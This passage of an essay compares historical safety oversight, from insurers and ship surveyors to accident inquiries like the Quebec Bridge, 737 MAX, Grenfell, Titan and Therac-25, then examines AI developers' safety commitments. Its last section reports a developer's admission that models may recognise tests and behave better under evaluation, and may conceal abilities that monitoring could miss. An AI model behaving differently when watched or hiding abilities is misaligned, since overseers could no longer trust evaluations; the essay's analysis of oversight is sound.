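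Insurers paid for UL's early work, but manufacturers' testing fees came to provide most of its income. This gives a laboratory a reason to please the firms it tests. UL was protected against this because insurers relied on its results and would have lost money on a careless approval. Popular Electronics' *Behind the UL Label* (1955) noted that the insurers' National Board of Fire Underwriters still sponsored the laboratory.

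Buyers also needed help judging safety products. When fire broke out at Chicago's Iroquois Theatre in 1903, stagehands threw a patent fire-extinguishing powder at the flames, but it had no effect, and about 600 people died. UL Research Institutes' *Lessons Learned From Chicago's Tragic Iroquois Theatre Fire* links the disaster to Merrill's decision in 1906 to label safety products that had passed his tests. By 1923, more than 6 million fire extinguishers carried the label.

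Wiring needed its own safety rules, because a label on a lamp covered only the lamp. Several rival wiring codes were in use by 1895, and insurers, electrical companies and engineers merged them into the National Electrical Code of 1897. At first, insurers could enforce the code by raising premiums or refusing cover. Cities then made it law at different times, mostly in the early twentieth century, and the federal workplace regulator adopted it in 1971. Private experts kept writing the code, but city inspectors could apply it to owners who had no insurance or were willing to pay higher premiums.

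Comparing electrical fires in cities that adopted the code early with those in cities that adopted it late would show what the law added. National fire losses are a poor substitute, because the country was also putting up more buildings and filling them with electrical equipment. Even so, the losses dismayed the National Board's members at their 1922 meeting, after decades of work on prevention (UL, 2019).

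### Ship surveyors and the load line

In 1760 marine underwriters who met at Lloyd's coffee house in London formed a private society to survey ships and print the results in a register. Surveyors graded the hull and the equipment separately, and "A1" became the mark of a first-class ship. A good grade helped an owner get cheaper insurance and attract cargo. This practice, called classification, spread to other countries in the nineteenth century.

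Conditions favoured ship surveys. Ships sank often, insurers paid for the losses, and a surveyor could examine a hull in dock. The economic historians Morgan Kelly, Cormac Ó Gráda and Peter Solar estimated in *Safety at Sea during the Industrial Revolution* (2021) that about 5 per cent of British ships sailing to the United States in the summers of the 1780s never returned. By the 1820s, losses on ocean routes had almost halved, long before Britain had effective safety laws for merchant ships. But the historians attributed the decline to iron reinforcement, better charts and simpler navigation manuals, so surveyors can take credit only for whatever they contributed to stronger hulls.

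Shipowners disliked some of the grades, and in 1799 they started a rival register. Competition nearly ruined both registers, which merged in 1834 as Lloyd's Register, under a committee of merchants, owners and underwriters. Owners now paid for surveys, and those who disliked one classification society's grade could try another society. This was still a problem in 1999, when the tanker *Erika* broke in two off Brittany a year after its owner had moved it to a different society. French courts later held that society partly responsible for the oil spill.

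Surveyors did little about overloading because they graded the ship, while the owner decided how much cargo it carried on each voyage. In *Our Seamen* (1873), the member of Parliament Samuel Plimsoll accused some owners of sending overloaded and overinsured ships to sea. He argued that insurers didn't stop them because many underwriters each insured a small share of a ship, so none had enough at stake to fight a suspicious claim. An owner with enough insurance might lose nothing when his ship sank, even if the crew died. Sailors who refused to board could go to prison.

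A royal commission advised against a compulsory load line in 1874, partly because it thought the law would weaken owners' sense of responsibility. The parliamentary committee on boilers had used the same argument three years earlier. Parliament acted anyway in 1876, after Plimsoll's angry protest in the Commons and a public campaign. Its Act required a line on the hull to show the greatest safe depth but let the owner decide where to paint it. Parliament fixed the position only in 1890, using tables that Lloyd's Register had prepared. As a private body, Lloyd's Register could work out where the line should go but couldn't impose it on an owner who preferred to carry more cargo.

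### Anaesthetists and malpractice claims

Medicine offers a useful comparison, because anaesthetists, like engineers, rely on machines that can kill quickly when a connection fails. In the early 1980s, anaesthetists were about 3 per cent of the doctors covered by the Harvard hospitals' own insurer but accounted for about 12 per cent of its payouts. A committee of anaesthetists studied the claims, and in 1985 the hospitals adopted monitoring standards that required an anaesthetist to stay in the room throughout, check blood pressure and heart rate at least every five minutes, and use an alarm that sounded if the breathing tube came loose. The American Society of Anesthesiologists adopted similar standards in 1986.

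In 1989 John Eichhorn, who helped to write the Harvard standards, reported 10 serious accidents caused by anaesthesia in 757,000 operations on relatively healthy patients before the standards, and one in 244,000 operations afterwards. The rate fell by about two-thirds. But even at the old rate, only about three accidents would be expected in the later period, and luck alone would produce one or none about one time in six.

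Premiums also fell. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2005 that anaesthetists paid less than $21,000 a year on average, less in real terms than twenty years earlier. Supporters often add that deaths from anaesthesia fell from about 1 in 5,000 operations to 1 in 200,000 or fewer, a claim the Institute of Medicine made famous in 1999. Robert Lagasse, an anaesthetist, disputed it in *Anesthesia Safety: Model or Myth?* (2002). He pointed out that studies define an anaesthetic death differently and cover different patients, and his own hospitals' records gave a rate of about 1 in 13,000.

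Daniel Bainbridge and colleagues combined 87 studies from many countries in 2012 and estimated deaths caused solely by anaesthesia.

| Period | Deaths per million anaesthetics |
|---|---|
| Before the 1970s | 357 |
| 1970s and 1980s | 52 |
| 1990s and 2000s | 34 |

Anaesthesia became much safer, but most of the improvement came too early for the 1985 standards to explain it. Better drugs, machines and training are likely causes. Evidence on the monitors themselves is also disappointing. A Danish-led trial of more than 20,000 patients, published in 1993, found that pulse oximeters, which measure oxygen in the blood, helped staff notice problems but didn't significantly reduce complications after surgery. The trial was too small to detect a change in deaths. Frederick Cheney and colleagues found in 2006 that the share of malpractice claims involving death or brain damage had fallen steadily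 since 1975, apparently regardless of how quickly the new monitors spread.

Malpractice claims probably also helped by giving anaesthetists a reason to examine their accidents together and a file of cases to study. The doctors then wrote rules that each of them could follow at modest cost. Few other specialties with high premiums did the same, so premiums alone can't explain why anaesthetists did.

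### Why cyber insurers did worse

Cyber insurance at first raised similar hopes. After California passed a law in 2002 that made companies report thefts of personal information, victims began to sue, and insurers offered to cover the costs. In 2012 the Department of Homeland Security brought experts together to discuss how to expand the market. It expected insurers to learn from claims which precautions worked and to reward clients who adopted them, as fire insurers had done with sprinklers.

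Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) argue in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* that cyber insurers mostly haven't made their clients more secure. Insurers usually send a client a questionnaire rather than engineers to test its computers, and most then set the premium by the client's revenue and industry. A company that spends heavily on security may therefore pay the same as a careless competitor. The answers can also mislead, since a company can truthfully report that it requires a second proof of identity at login but leave some old accounts without it. Atkinson knew of a similar problem in mills, where hose makers used to advise owners to hang up cheap, useless hose to satisfy the insurance inspector.

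Claims records were less useful to cyber insurers than they had been to fire insurers. Companies hid many attacks, and insurers sometimes avoided recording the details for fear that a client's victims would use them in court. Attackers also changed their methods when defences improved, which made past claims a weaker guide to future losses. Ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a company's files and demand payment, surged in 2019 and 2020. Insurers had not expected the surge and raised premiums sharply.

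One weakness in widely used software can also hit thousands of clients on the same day, much as the Chicago fire hit every insurer in the city. Insurers have responded by capping cover and excluding some of the worst attacks, including those by foreign states. They are withdrawing cover for AI damage in a similar way. State regulators have approved more than 80 per cent of insurers' requests to exclude it from corporate policies, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026).

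Cyber insurance didn't fail completely. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits nervous insurers with making multi-factor authentication standard in industry. Schwarcz and Wolff accept that insurers sometimes require it, but doubt that insurers can tell whether clients use it properly. They base their case on how insurers set prices and don't compare break-ins at insured and uninsured companies. Their evidence shows that companies mostly didn't get the expected reward for good security, which falls slightly short of proving that insurance had no effect.

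Scholars disagree about which of these histories is typical. Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue, two law professors, argue in an article for the Cato Institute that insurers often regulate better than governments. They reason that insurers have claims data and lose money when they misjudge a risk, which officials usually don't. Insurers can also price a precaution and let each client decide whether it is worth buying. The article describes product-liability insurers who review designs and pollution insurers who send engineers to landfills. Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz replied in 2022 that most such efforts only limit the moral hazard that insurance creates.

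Workers' compensation, which makes employers pay for injuries regardless of fault, provides better evidence than a list of insurers' activities, since the same inspection is consistent with either view. Insurers adjust large employers' premiums to their injury records. Michael Moore and Kip Viscusi estimated in 1989 that American deaths at work would be up to a third higher without workers' compensation. But Price Fishback found that deaths in coal mines rose when states introduced such rules in the early twentieth century. He suggested that employers couldn't easily supervise miners scattered underground, and that miners took more risks once compensation was certain.

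### Whether lawsuits made products safer

Courts can demand more of a company than its industry's own standards do. In 1932 an American appeals court found a tugboat owner liable for cargo lost in a storm because his tugs had no working radio to receive weather warnings. Few tugs carried one, but the judge, Learned Hand, wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting a useful device. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites the case to argue that voluntary standards can acquire legal force, since American courts consider what was reasonable as well as what was usual. A victim's lawyer can cite a written standard in court, but a company that followed the standard can still be found liable.

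Small aircraft provide an unusually good test of whether this prevents accidents. American makers shipped 17,811 small aircraft in 1978 and 928 in 1994, and blamed lawsuits over old planes for much of the decline. In 1994 Congress barred most claims against the maker once a small aircraft was 18 years old. *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (2012), by Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok, compared accidents among aircraft past that limit with accidents among aircraft still open to such claims, allowing for age and other differences.

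Accidents fell by about 14 per cent after the cut-off for manufacturers' liability, though they should have risen if liability was keeping the planes safe. Pilots of exempt aircraft flew less at night and took more precautions, such as filing flight plans, probably because they or their families could no longer expect compensation from the manufacturer.

The study is strong evidence that product liability can make users less careful. It can't show whether liability made the planes better, because engineers had designed every exempt aircraft at least 18 years earlier. Fear of lawsuits would affect a manufacturer's next model, and that effect is much harder to isolate. In 2007, Paul Rubin and Joanna Shepherd made a broader comparison of American states that limited lawsuits at different times between 1981 and 2000. They found that the limits were associated with about 24,000 fewer accidental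 deaths overall, perhaps because medicines and safety equipment became cheaper. But states that limit lawsuits may differ in other ways, and a product designed for the whole country won't become more dangerous in one state because that state changed its law.

### Losses an insurer can count

Private pressure worked best where accidents were common and the person who could prevent them also paid for them. Mill fires met both conditions. Shipwrecks met them only in part, because shipowners paid for the loss of the hull but not for the deaths of the crew. Anaesthesia met them because injured patients knew whom to sue, and claims were frequent enough to affect every doctor's insurance premium.

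Insurers need frequent accidents partly because it takes many to show whether a precaution works. Suppose half of an insurer's clients have a device that halves accidents. By the usual statistical standards, the insurer needs about 70 accidents to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Atkinson's company had about 39 fires a year, so it would have needed two years. If it had counted only fires that cost it $5,000 or more, which caused about four-fifths of its losses, it would have needed about 27 years. An industry with one disaster a decade would need 700 years.

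Even the factory mutuals therefore couldn't rely on claims data alone. Atkinson found that only three of his ten classes had enough mills to establish a rule, and he warned that an insurer who used only statistics would fail. He depended on inspectors who understood fire and on tests of oils, doors and hoses. An insurer can do the same for a rare danger if engineers already understand how it arises and can test the remedy. Boiler insurers could do this for corroded plates, but cyber insurers usually couldn't do it for future attacks.

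This record supports Trout's point that insurers have the fewest claims to learn from when catastrophes are rare, which is where he thinks insurers could help most. They can also avoid a danger they don't understand by excluding it from the policy. The builder may then carry on without insurance, as some British factory owners did with boilers their insurers had rejected.

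## What accident inquiries show about engineers checking their own work

When insurers refuse to cover a new danger because they don't understand it, safety depends mostly on the judgement of the engineers who build the machine. Official inquiries show that judgement most closely, because investigators can demand the letters, test results and emails that companies normally keep private.

### The Quebec Bridge

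Canadian promoters planned the Quebec Bridge with a main span of 1,800 feet, which would have been the longest in the world. On 29 August 1907 the half-built southern side fell into the St Lawrence and killed 75 workers. The Royal Commission's *Quebec Bridge Inquiry Report* (1908), written by three engineers, found that the lower chords, the huge steel members along the bottom of the bridge, had failed. They buckled under loads that the builders should have expected.

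Peter Szlapka had designed the chords for the contractor, the Phoenix Bridge Company of Pennsylvania. Theodore Cooper, one of the most respected bridge engineers in North America, had approved them as consultant to the bridge's owner. The Canadian government helped finance the bridge and had the right to approve the plans, but it didn't check the work itself.

The government almost hired an engineer to review Cooper's work. In 1903 Cooper proposed letting the steel carry higher stresses, and the government's bridge engineer objected in writing. Collingwood Schreiber, the senior official in charge, sided with Cooper but suggested hiring another bridge engineer to examine each drawing. Cooper protested that this "puts me in the position of a subordinate, which I cannot accept". Phoenix's chief engineer, John Deans, also lobbied against the plan, because he wanted Cooper's approval to be final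 and the government's to be "a mere formality". Cooper travelled to Ottawa, and the government dropped the idea. Schreiber still formally had to approve every plan, but he never questioned any of Cooper's decisions.

Cooper was nearly 70 and too ill to travel much, and he never visited the site while the steelwork was going up. He paid his assistants out of his own inadequate salary. *Quebec Bridge, part 2* (Griggs, 2016) quotes his testimony that when he couldn't study something properly, he accepted it partly on "my faith in Mr. Szlapka's ability and probity". As a result, parts of the design that seemed to have two experts behind them had only one. Everyone else trusted Cooper, and the Royal Commission concluded that his reputation had created "a false feeling of security".

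Neither man corrected a basic error in the bridge's estimated weight. Designers have to estimate a bridge's weight before they can draw it, then revise the estimate as the drawings progress. The owner could not afford design work between 1900 and 1903, and in the rush that followed, both sides forgot to revise the estimate. This mistake alone would have overstressed the finished bridge enough to condemn it.

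The chords showed signs of failure several weeks before the bridge collapsed. On 6 August Norman McLure, Cooper's inspector at the site, reported a bend where two of them met. Deans maintained that the factory had caused it, McLure was sure the steel had been straight when the crew installed it, and Cooper guessed something had hit it. They were still exchanging letters about it three weeks later, when a different chord was found to be badly bent. According to Engineers Ireland's *The Quebec Bridge collapse*, the bowing in one member had grown from 19 to 57 millimetres in two weeks.

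An inspector named Kinloch, who had no technical training, insisted that the bend was new, and the engineers tried to talk him out of it. Phoenix's resident engineer trusted the calculations, which put the stress far below its expected maximum. The foreman said he would stop work but changed his mind overnight. The owner's chief engineer, who knew he wasn't qualified to judge, let the work continue. He wrote that a halt would have a very bad "moral effect" and that they might lose their workers for the season.

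McLure took the measurements to New York, and at 12.16 on 29 August Cooper telegraphed Phoenix's office in Pennsylvania to add no more load to the bridge. He thought work had already stopped. Deans read the telegram at about three and didn't pass the order to the site. Phoenix's engineers discussed the problem late that afternoon and decided to wait until morning. The bridge fell at almost the minute they made that decision. The Royal Commission believed that nobody could have saved the bridge after 27 August, but that better judgement might have saved the workers.

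The Quebec Bridge commission blamed errors of judgement by Szlapka and Cooper, and ruled out neglect, a wish to economise and ignorance of common professional knowledge. The owner paid Phoenix by the pound of steel, so the company had no financial reason to make the bridge too light. The case is therefore troubling for anyone who relies on professional duty to keep designs safe, because two able engineers with little to gain from a weak design still produced one. Kranakis's *Fixing the Blame* (2004) rejects the emphasis on two individuals and traces their errors to how the companies organised the project. The commission's own evidence strongly supports her argument. The commissioners wrote that several engineers should advise on an entirely new problem, although they thought most experts of the day would have relied on one man.

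The Canadian government took over the second attempt to build the Quebec Bridge and appointed a board of engineers, who disagreed so firmly about the design that the minister added two more members. The extra reviewers didn't prevent every mistake, and in 1916 the new central span fell while workers were lifting it into place, killing 13 of them. The bridge opened the next year and still stands.

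### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), a powerful regulator, oversaw the certification of Boeing's 737 MAX, but it delegated much of the checking to Boeing's own staff. The Transportation Department's inspector general reported that the FAA initially delegated 28 of the MAX's 87 certification plans and had delegated 79 of 91 by November 2016.

The MAX's larger engines tended to push its nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal tail. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time to measure the angle of the wing to the oncoming air. On a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, a false reading triggered MCAS repeatedly and the pilots lost control. The two crashes killed 346 people.

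In September 2020 the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure published the fullest American inquiry, which found that Boeing had known of the danger for years. In 2012 a company test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation in a simulator, and described the result as catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would react within four seconds. In 2015 a Boeing engineer asked colleagues whether one failed sensor could trigger MCAS. The following year Boeing let each activation move the tail about four times as far as first planned.

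Boeing had a strong commercial reason to make MCAS sound minor. Airbus's rival aircraft was selling quickly, and Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each MAX if its pilots needed simulator training. Boeing persuaded the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the officials who agreed didn't know about the more powerful version. In 2021 the company admitted to prosecutors that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS.

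The Boeing employees who acted for the FAA could have objected, but their careers depended on Boeing. In a 2016 company survey, 39 per cent of respondents said they had perceived undue pressure. The FAA could also have grounded the aircraft. After the Lion Air crash, its analysts estimated that, without a fix, the MAX might have 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The agency told pilots how to respond and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. The FAA's own officials made that decision, so delegation can't excuse it.

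A committee of aviation experts appointed by the Transportation Secretary judged delegation much more favourably, reporting in January 2020 that the system was sound and let the FAA concentrate on the most important questions. The wider record gives this view some support. Between February 2009 and January 2025, accidents on the larger American airlines killed only two passengers, and manufacturers' employees had approved many parts of the aircraft those airlines flew. Congress kept delegation when it changed the law in December 2020, but it gave the FAA a say in choosing Boeing's delegates and introduced penalties for managers who interfere with them.

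### Grenfell Tower

A fire at Grenfell Tower, a 24-storey block of flats in west London, killed 72 people in June 2017. It started in a kitchen and spread up the outside of the building through cladding that the owners had recently added. The panels had a core of polyethylene, a plastic that burns fiercely.

The public inquiry's final report, in September 2024, accused the makers of "systematic dishonesty". Arconic, which made the panels, had tested them in 2005 in the folded form later used at Grenfell, and they had performed far worse than flat, riveted panels. The inquiry found that the company deliberately concealed the extent of the danger. Arconic denies misleading anyone. In 2015 one of its technical managers wrote in an email that the material was dangerous on facades and that the firm should urgently switch to a fire-resistant version. He described this as a technical and apparently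 "anti-commercial" opinion.

Celotex, which made most of the insulation, got it through a large fire test by hiding fire-resistant boards in the test wall. It then marketed the product without mentioning the boards.

Architects and contractors relied on certificates from private bodies such as the British Board of Agrément, which earned fees from the manufacturers it assessed. In 2008 the Board certified Arconic's panels without having seen the bad fire-test result. The inquiry blamed the Board's incompetence and its failure to manage the conflict between keeping customers and examining their products rigorously. Unlike Underwriters Laboratories, the Board had no backing from insurers to help it resist commercial pressure.

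Many people at Grenfell could have rejected the cladding, and each assumed that someone else had checked it. The fire consultants wrote that the refurbishment would have "no adverse effect" on the spread of fire up the outside of the building, and promised to confirm this with an analysis that they never produced. The local council's inspectors could legally have rejected the design, but approved it without checking it properly. Government officials had known since a test in 2001 that similar panels burned violently, yet they kept the result confidential and didn't tighten the rules.

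Grenfell is therefore as much a failure of government as of the industry. It also differs from Quebec, where Cooper would probably have welcomed proof that a chord was weak. A manufacturer that hides a test result can mislead even a careful reviewer, so reviewers need the right to see every test, including unfavorable ones.

### The Titan submersible

OceanGate, an American company, avoided outside reviewers altogether. Its submersible *Titan* imploded on the way down to the wreck of the *Titanic* on 18 June 2023, killing all five people aboard. *Titan*'s hull was a carbon-fibre cylinder with titanium ends glued on, whereas deep-diving craft usually have spherical hulls of steel or titanium.

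The U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of the Marine Board of Investigation* (2025) states that no country had registered OceanGate's submersible Titan and no classification society had surveyed it. Stockton Rush, the company's chief executive, was also the main pilot and, according to employees, effectively the safety officer. He approved the design, the dives and the response to any problem. OceanGate called its paying passengers "mission specialists", which the investigators considered a way to disguise the fact that they were passengers.

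Rush received plenty of warnings:

- In January 2018 his director of marine operations, David Lochridge, reported safety problems with the first hull. Rush said that Lochridge's approach was "fundamentally opposite" to his own, and soon dismissed him.
- In March 2018 members of the Marine Technology Society, a professional body, drafted a letter warning of a possible catastrophe. The society's board decided that its by-laws didn't allow it to send the letter, although Rush saw a draft.
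- In 2019 an experienced submersible operator heard loud cracking on a test dive and told Rush that the hull might fail. The director of engineering refused to approve that year's *Titanic* expedition. Inspectors then found a large crack in the hull, and Rush dismissed the director.
- In 2022 passengers in the second hull heard a loud bang near the surface. A contractor who raised this and other concerns heard from a manager that she lacked an "explorer mindset".

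OceanGate relied on sensors to detect hull damage in time for the crew to surface. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Marine transportation safety investigation report M23A0169*, published in June 2026, found that the company had never shown that the acoustic alarm would sound early enough. The company also never confirmed that the hull it had built was as strong as calculated. Readings from 2022 contained signs of serious damage, but OceanGate either missed, misunderstood or ignored them.

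Rush died in his own submersible, which counts against the steamboat-era argument that engineers would take care because their own lives were at stake. The risk of death gives a builder a reason to be careful only if he believes it is real, and the U.S. Coast Guard described Rush as overconfident in his design. He also had urgent financial reasons to keep diving. OceanGate spent customers' payments on running costs before taking them on their dives, and in 2023 it asked employees to go without pay for a time.

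Officials had chances to intervene. Lochridge complained to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration in 2018, but the agency didn't investigate promptly or coordinate properly with the Coast Guard. Canadian officials knew that *Titan* was operating from Newfoundland but not that it was unregistered. The NTSB's *Hull Failure and Implosion of Submersible Titan* (2025), the federal accident investigators' report, called both American regulations and the voluntary guidance for such vessels insufficient.

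*Titan* is the only case here that can be usefully compared with others of its kind, in this case other commercial submersibles. The U.S. Coast Guard says established deep-sea practice, including outside review, helped give them a strong safety record. That is decent evidence that voluntary classification works for operators who accept it, though there are too few deep-diving craft to measure the benefit. The scheme's weakness was that Rush could refuse to take part. International guidelines for passenger submersibles have existed since 2001, and the Transportation Safety Board of Canada now wants them made binding because safety still depends largely on what owners choose to do.

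### Watt's campaign against high-pressure steam

Engineers have sometimes tried to keep a dangerous machine off the market themselves, as James Watt did around 1800. His engines used steam at 5 to 15 pounds per square inch. He knew that higher pressure would give more power for less money, but he thought the risk of explosions was unacceptable (Leveson's essay on steam and software, reprinted in IEEE PSES's *Product Safety Engineering Newsletter*, 2021).

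Watt's patent had let him and his partner, Matthew Boulton, hold back rival designs, but it expired in 1800. Richard Trevithick in England and Oliver Evans in the United States soon built high-pressure engines. Watt refused to build such engines, but that couldn't stop others, because customers wanted the extra power and other engineers, many of them poorly trained, were willing to supply it. He could only warn the public. After one of Trevithick's boilers exploded in 1803, Trevithick complained that Boulton and Watt were spreading exaggerated accounts of it in newspapers and private letters.

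Leveson writes that the campaign slowed the adoption of high-pressure steam in England, and that public pressure made manufacturers add safety devices. But Watt was also protecting his own product from a cheaper competitor, so buyers had reason to discount his warnings even though he was right about the explosions. A parliamentary committee recommended frequent boiler inspections in 1817, but the recommendation had no effect.

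High-pressure steam eventually became safe and very useful, which makes Watt's position look too cautious in hindsight. Leveson prefers the example of Elihu Thomson, an electrical engineer in the 1880s who thought high-voltage current was dangerous but worked on safety devices for it instead of opposing it. He argued that a company with better devices would have a commercial advantage. That strategy suits dangers that engineers already know how to control, but boiler-makers in Watt's time didn't yet understand why boilers burst.

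### Codes of ethics and licences

The codes of ethics that American engineering societies adopted shortly before the First World War mostly protected clients and fellow engineers. Under the American Institute of Electrical Engineers' code of 1912, protecting a client's or employer's interests was the engineer's "first professional obligation". The civil engineers' code of 1914 didn't mention public safety. The main societies didn't tell members to hold the safety, health and welfare of the public "paramount" until the 1970s.

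Although an engineering society can expel members who break its code, it can do little for a member who loses a job by following it. In 1972 the Bay Area Rapid Transit system, a new railway around San Francisco, dismissed three engineers who had warned that its automatic train control was unsafe. A few months later a train ran off the end of the track at Fremont. The electrical engineers' society supported the three in their lawsuit, which they settled for a total of $75,000.

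Some engineers do put their duty first at great risk to themselves. In 1978 William LeMessurier discovered that a strong enough storm might bring down the Citicorp Center, a New York skyscraper whose structure he had designed. He told the owners and the city, and welders secretly strengthened the joints at night. Few engineers come closer to the conscientious kind that the economic model leaves out. But LeMessurier would also have faced ruin if the tower had fallen, and the people living nearby learned of the danger only in 1995.

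Licensing gives a state more power than a code gives a society, because the state can stop an incompetent engineer from practising. Wyoming passed the first American licensing law for engineers in 1907 because its state engineer was tired of bad maps from untrained people claiming water rights. Safety became a stronger motive later. California began to license civil engineers in 1929, after the St Francis Dam burst and killed more than 400 people, and Texas followed in 1937, after a gas explosion at a school killed about 300. By about 1950 every state had a licensing law.

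Most of these laws exempt engineers who work on their own employer's products. Only about one American engineer in five holds a licence, and the engineers who designed MCAS didn't need one. Manufacturers can reasonably argue that a company answers for its products in court, and that one engineer's signature means little on a machine that thousands of people designed. But the exemption removes a useful protection, since a licensed engineer who refuses to sign can tell the boss that signing would put the licence at risk.

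The exemption can contribute to fatal accidents. In September 2018, a utility's crew replaced an old gas main north of Boston without moving the sensors that controlled the pressure. Gas surged into homes, starting fires and explosions that killed one person and damaged more than 100 buildings. Federal investigators found that no licensed engineer had reviewed the plans, because Massachusetts exempted utilities from needing that review. The state ended the exemption within four months.

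Nobody seems to have measured whether licensing engineers reduces accidents. States adopted their laws over four decades, which should allow a comparison, but structural failures are rare and early records are poor. Research on other occupations is mixed. A White House review in 2015 reported that most studies had found licensing did not improve quality or safety. Sidney Carroll and Robert Gaston found in 1981 that states with stricter rules for electricians had more accidental electrocutions, perhaps because householders did more of their own wiring. But Mark Anderson and colleagues estimated that early American laws requiring midwives to hold licences cut deaths in childbirth by roughly 7 per cent. Licensing engineers may also reduce accidents, but people believe it does mainly because the idea is plausible.

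### Therac-25 and the refusal to license programmers

Software engineers had their own warning from the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine made by the state-owned Atomic Energy of Canada Limited. Between 1985 and 1987 it gave massive overdoses to at least six patients, and three died as a result. One man in Texas should have received about 180 rads and probably received more than 16,000.

The Therac-25 could treat patients with a weak electron beam, or with X-rays made by firing a much stronger beam at a metal target. If an operator selected X-rays by mistake and corrected the entry within about eight seconds, the software could leave the beam at high power with no target in the way. An older model, the Therac-20, contained a similar error, but its separate hardware interlocks shut the beam off. The Therac-25's designers had removed those interlocks because they trusted the software.

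Leveson and Clark Turner published the standard investigation in 1993. They found that one person had written the software. They also found that the company's safety analysis largely ignored programming errors and put the chance that the computer would select the wrong energy at 1 in 100 billion, with no apparent basis. After an overdose in Ontario, the company blamed a switch and claimed to have made the machine at least 100,000 times safer. When hospitals later reported more injuries, the company told them that an overdose was impossible. A hospital physicist and an operator in Texas then reproduced the fault themselves.

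The US Food and Drug Administration had allowed the Therac-25 to be sold as equivalent to earlier models, without examining its software. The agency declared the machine defective in 1986, but hospitals kept treating patients with it until early 1987, after another fatal overdose. The company then had to add independent hardware interlocks. Users, who had begun to share their experiences, did as much as the regulator to find out what was wrong.

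Texas began licensing software engineers in 1998. The Association for Computing Machinery, the main American society of computer scientists, opposed licensing in 1999, arguing that the field had too little settled knowledge to test and that a licence would give the public false confidence. Leveson, an expert on the Therac-25 case, helped write a report for the association that reached the same conclusion. David Parnas, another prominent software engineer, thought licensing was worthwhile because too many programmers lacked basic training.

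The association had a good argument about examinations, since a test of beams and circuits would not have caught the Therac-25 error. But its decision also left programmers without an equivalent of the civil engineer's right to refuse to sign. The association and another society did adopt a code under which software engineers were to approve software only if they had good reason to think it safe, but no employer had to honour it. An American licensing examination for software engineers opened in 2013, but only 81 people took it in six years, and the organisers withdrew it.

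### What disasters can't prove

All of these inquiries began with a disaster, so selection bias limits what they can show. If most structures have only one reviewer, most structures that collapse will also have had only one, even if a second reviewer would have made no difference.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) cites the "checkered track record" of companies that check their own work as a reason for independent audits of AI developers. Cases like Grenfell can support that argument by showing how self-checking fails, but they don't show that it usually does. Inquiries are also prone to hindsight. The U.S. Coast Guard repeatedly suggests that a particular safety officer, manual or inspection might have prevented the loss of *Titan*, but Rush had already dismissed two senior people who tried to do that job.

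In 1976 two Swiss engineers, Miroslav Matousek and Jörg Schneider, examined about 800 cases of damage to structures. They judged that careful reading by the next person in the process would have revealed about a third of the errors, and that extra checks would have revealed more than half. Those estimates are probably too high, because an error is easier to see after the damage has occurred, but they are still strong evidence that a second reviewer would catch some errors.

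The presence of regulators is a serious objection to blaming these disasters on self-checking. The FAA had the power to ground the MAX, and the council could have rejected Grenfell's cladding, so both disasters count against external regulation as the two countries practised it. But in both cases officials depended on information from people the manufacturer paid, which means the regulation still relied partly on self-checking. That doesn't explain everything, since British officials withheld the results of their own fire test and the FAA discounted its own forecast of more crashes.

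Legal authority was therefore not enough without officials who understood the design, could see the bad test results and were willing to delay the work. Private reviewers can also understand the design and see bad test results, and nuclear operators' own inspectors often do. At Quebec and at OceanGate, however, the person who most needed a reviewer was able to refuse one.

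## How AI developers have kept their own safety commitments

AI developers can usually refuse a reviewer as well. Brundage and colleagues report that most outside assessments of AI systems rely on public information. A developer that does open its files does so under a private contract, and can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. But since 2023 the leading developers have made enough promises, and had enough accidents, for outsiders to start comparing what they said with what they did.

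### What the developers claim

Leading developers claim that they can train models to behave broadly as intended, detect when a model doesn't, and hold it back if the risk is too high, though none claims to have solved alignment.

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic argues that severe, unnoticed misalignment throughout a model is "very unlikely", and that its models probably aren't concealing strong abilities. It expects its monitoring and other safeguards to prevent a catastrophe from most kinds of misalignment, but calls prevention only "somewhat likely" for the worst kind, which would affect everything a model does. The company admits that models may recognise its tests more often than it believes, and so behave better in them than elsewhere.

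AI developers' promise to hold back comes from their safety frameworks, which call for stricter safeguards once a model reaches set thresholds of dangerous ability, such as helping someone build a biological weapon. Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023. OpenAI followed that December, and Google DeepMind in May 2024.

### Promises to governments

In July 2023 seven companies, including all three of these developers, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. They promised to have people attack their models to find dangerous behaviour, to protect the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy), and to report publicly on what their models could do. Nine more companies had signed by July 2024.

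*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scores each company on 30 yes-or-no tests drawn from the commitments, based on what the company had published by the end of 2024.

| Companies | Average score |
|---|---|
| Seven that signed in July 2023 | 69% |
| Eight that signed in September 2023 | 45% |
| Apple, which signed in July 2024 | 13% |
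| All 16 | 53% |

OpenAI scored highest at 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic at 80 and Google at 77. The earliest AI developers to sign did best, although the scores measure disclosure rather than safety. In the chemical industry's voluntary programme, by contrast, the firms that polluted more than expected were keener to join.

The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero. The paper gives the average for this commitment as 17 per cent in one place and 22.9 per cent in another. Only the lower figure can be right, because the other five companies scored at most two-thirds each, so the average can be no higher than 21 per cent.

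A low score may only mean that a company did not publish what it had done. The companies had promised to publish information under just one of the eight commitments, and a firm has good reason not to describe its security measures. Some high scores were just as uninformative, since companies that make no images or audio got full marks for labelling AI-made images and audio. The scoring also took a lot of judgement. Two researchers scored every item separately and agreed on 76 per cent of them, compared with about half if they had scored at random.

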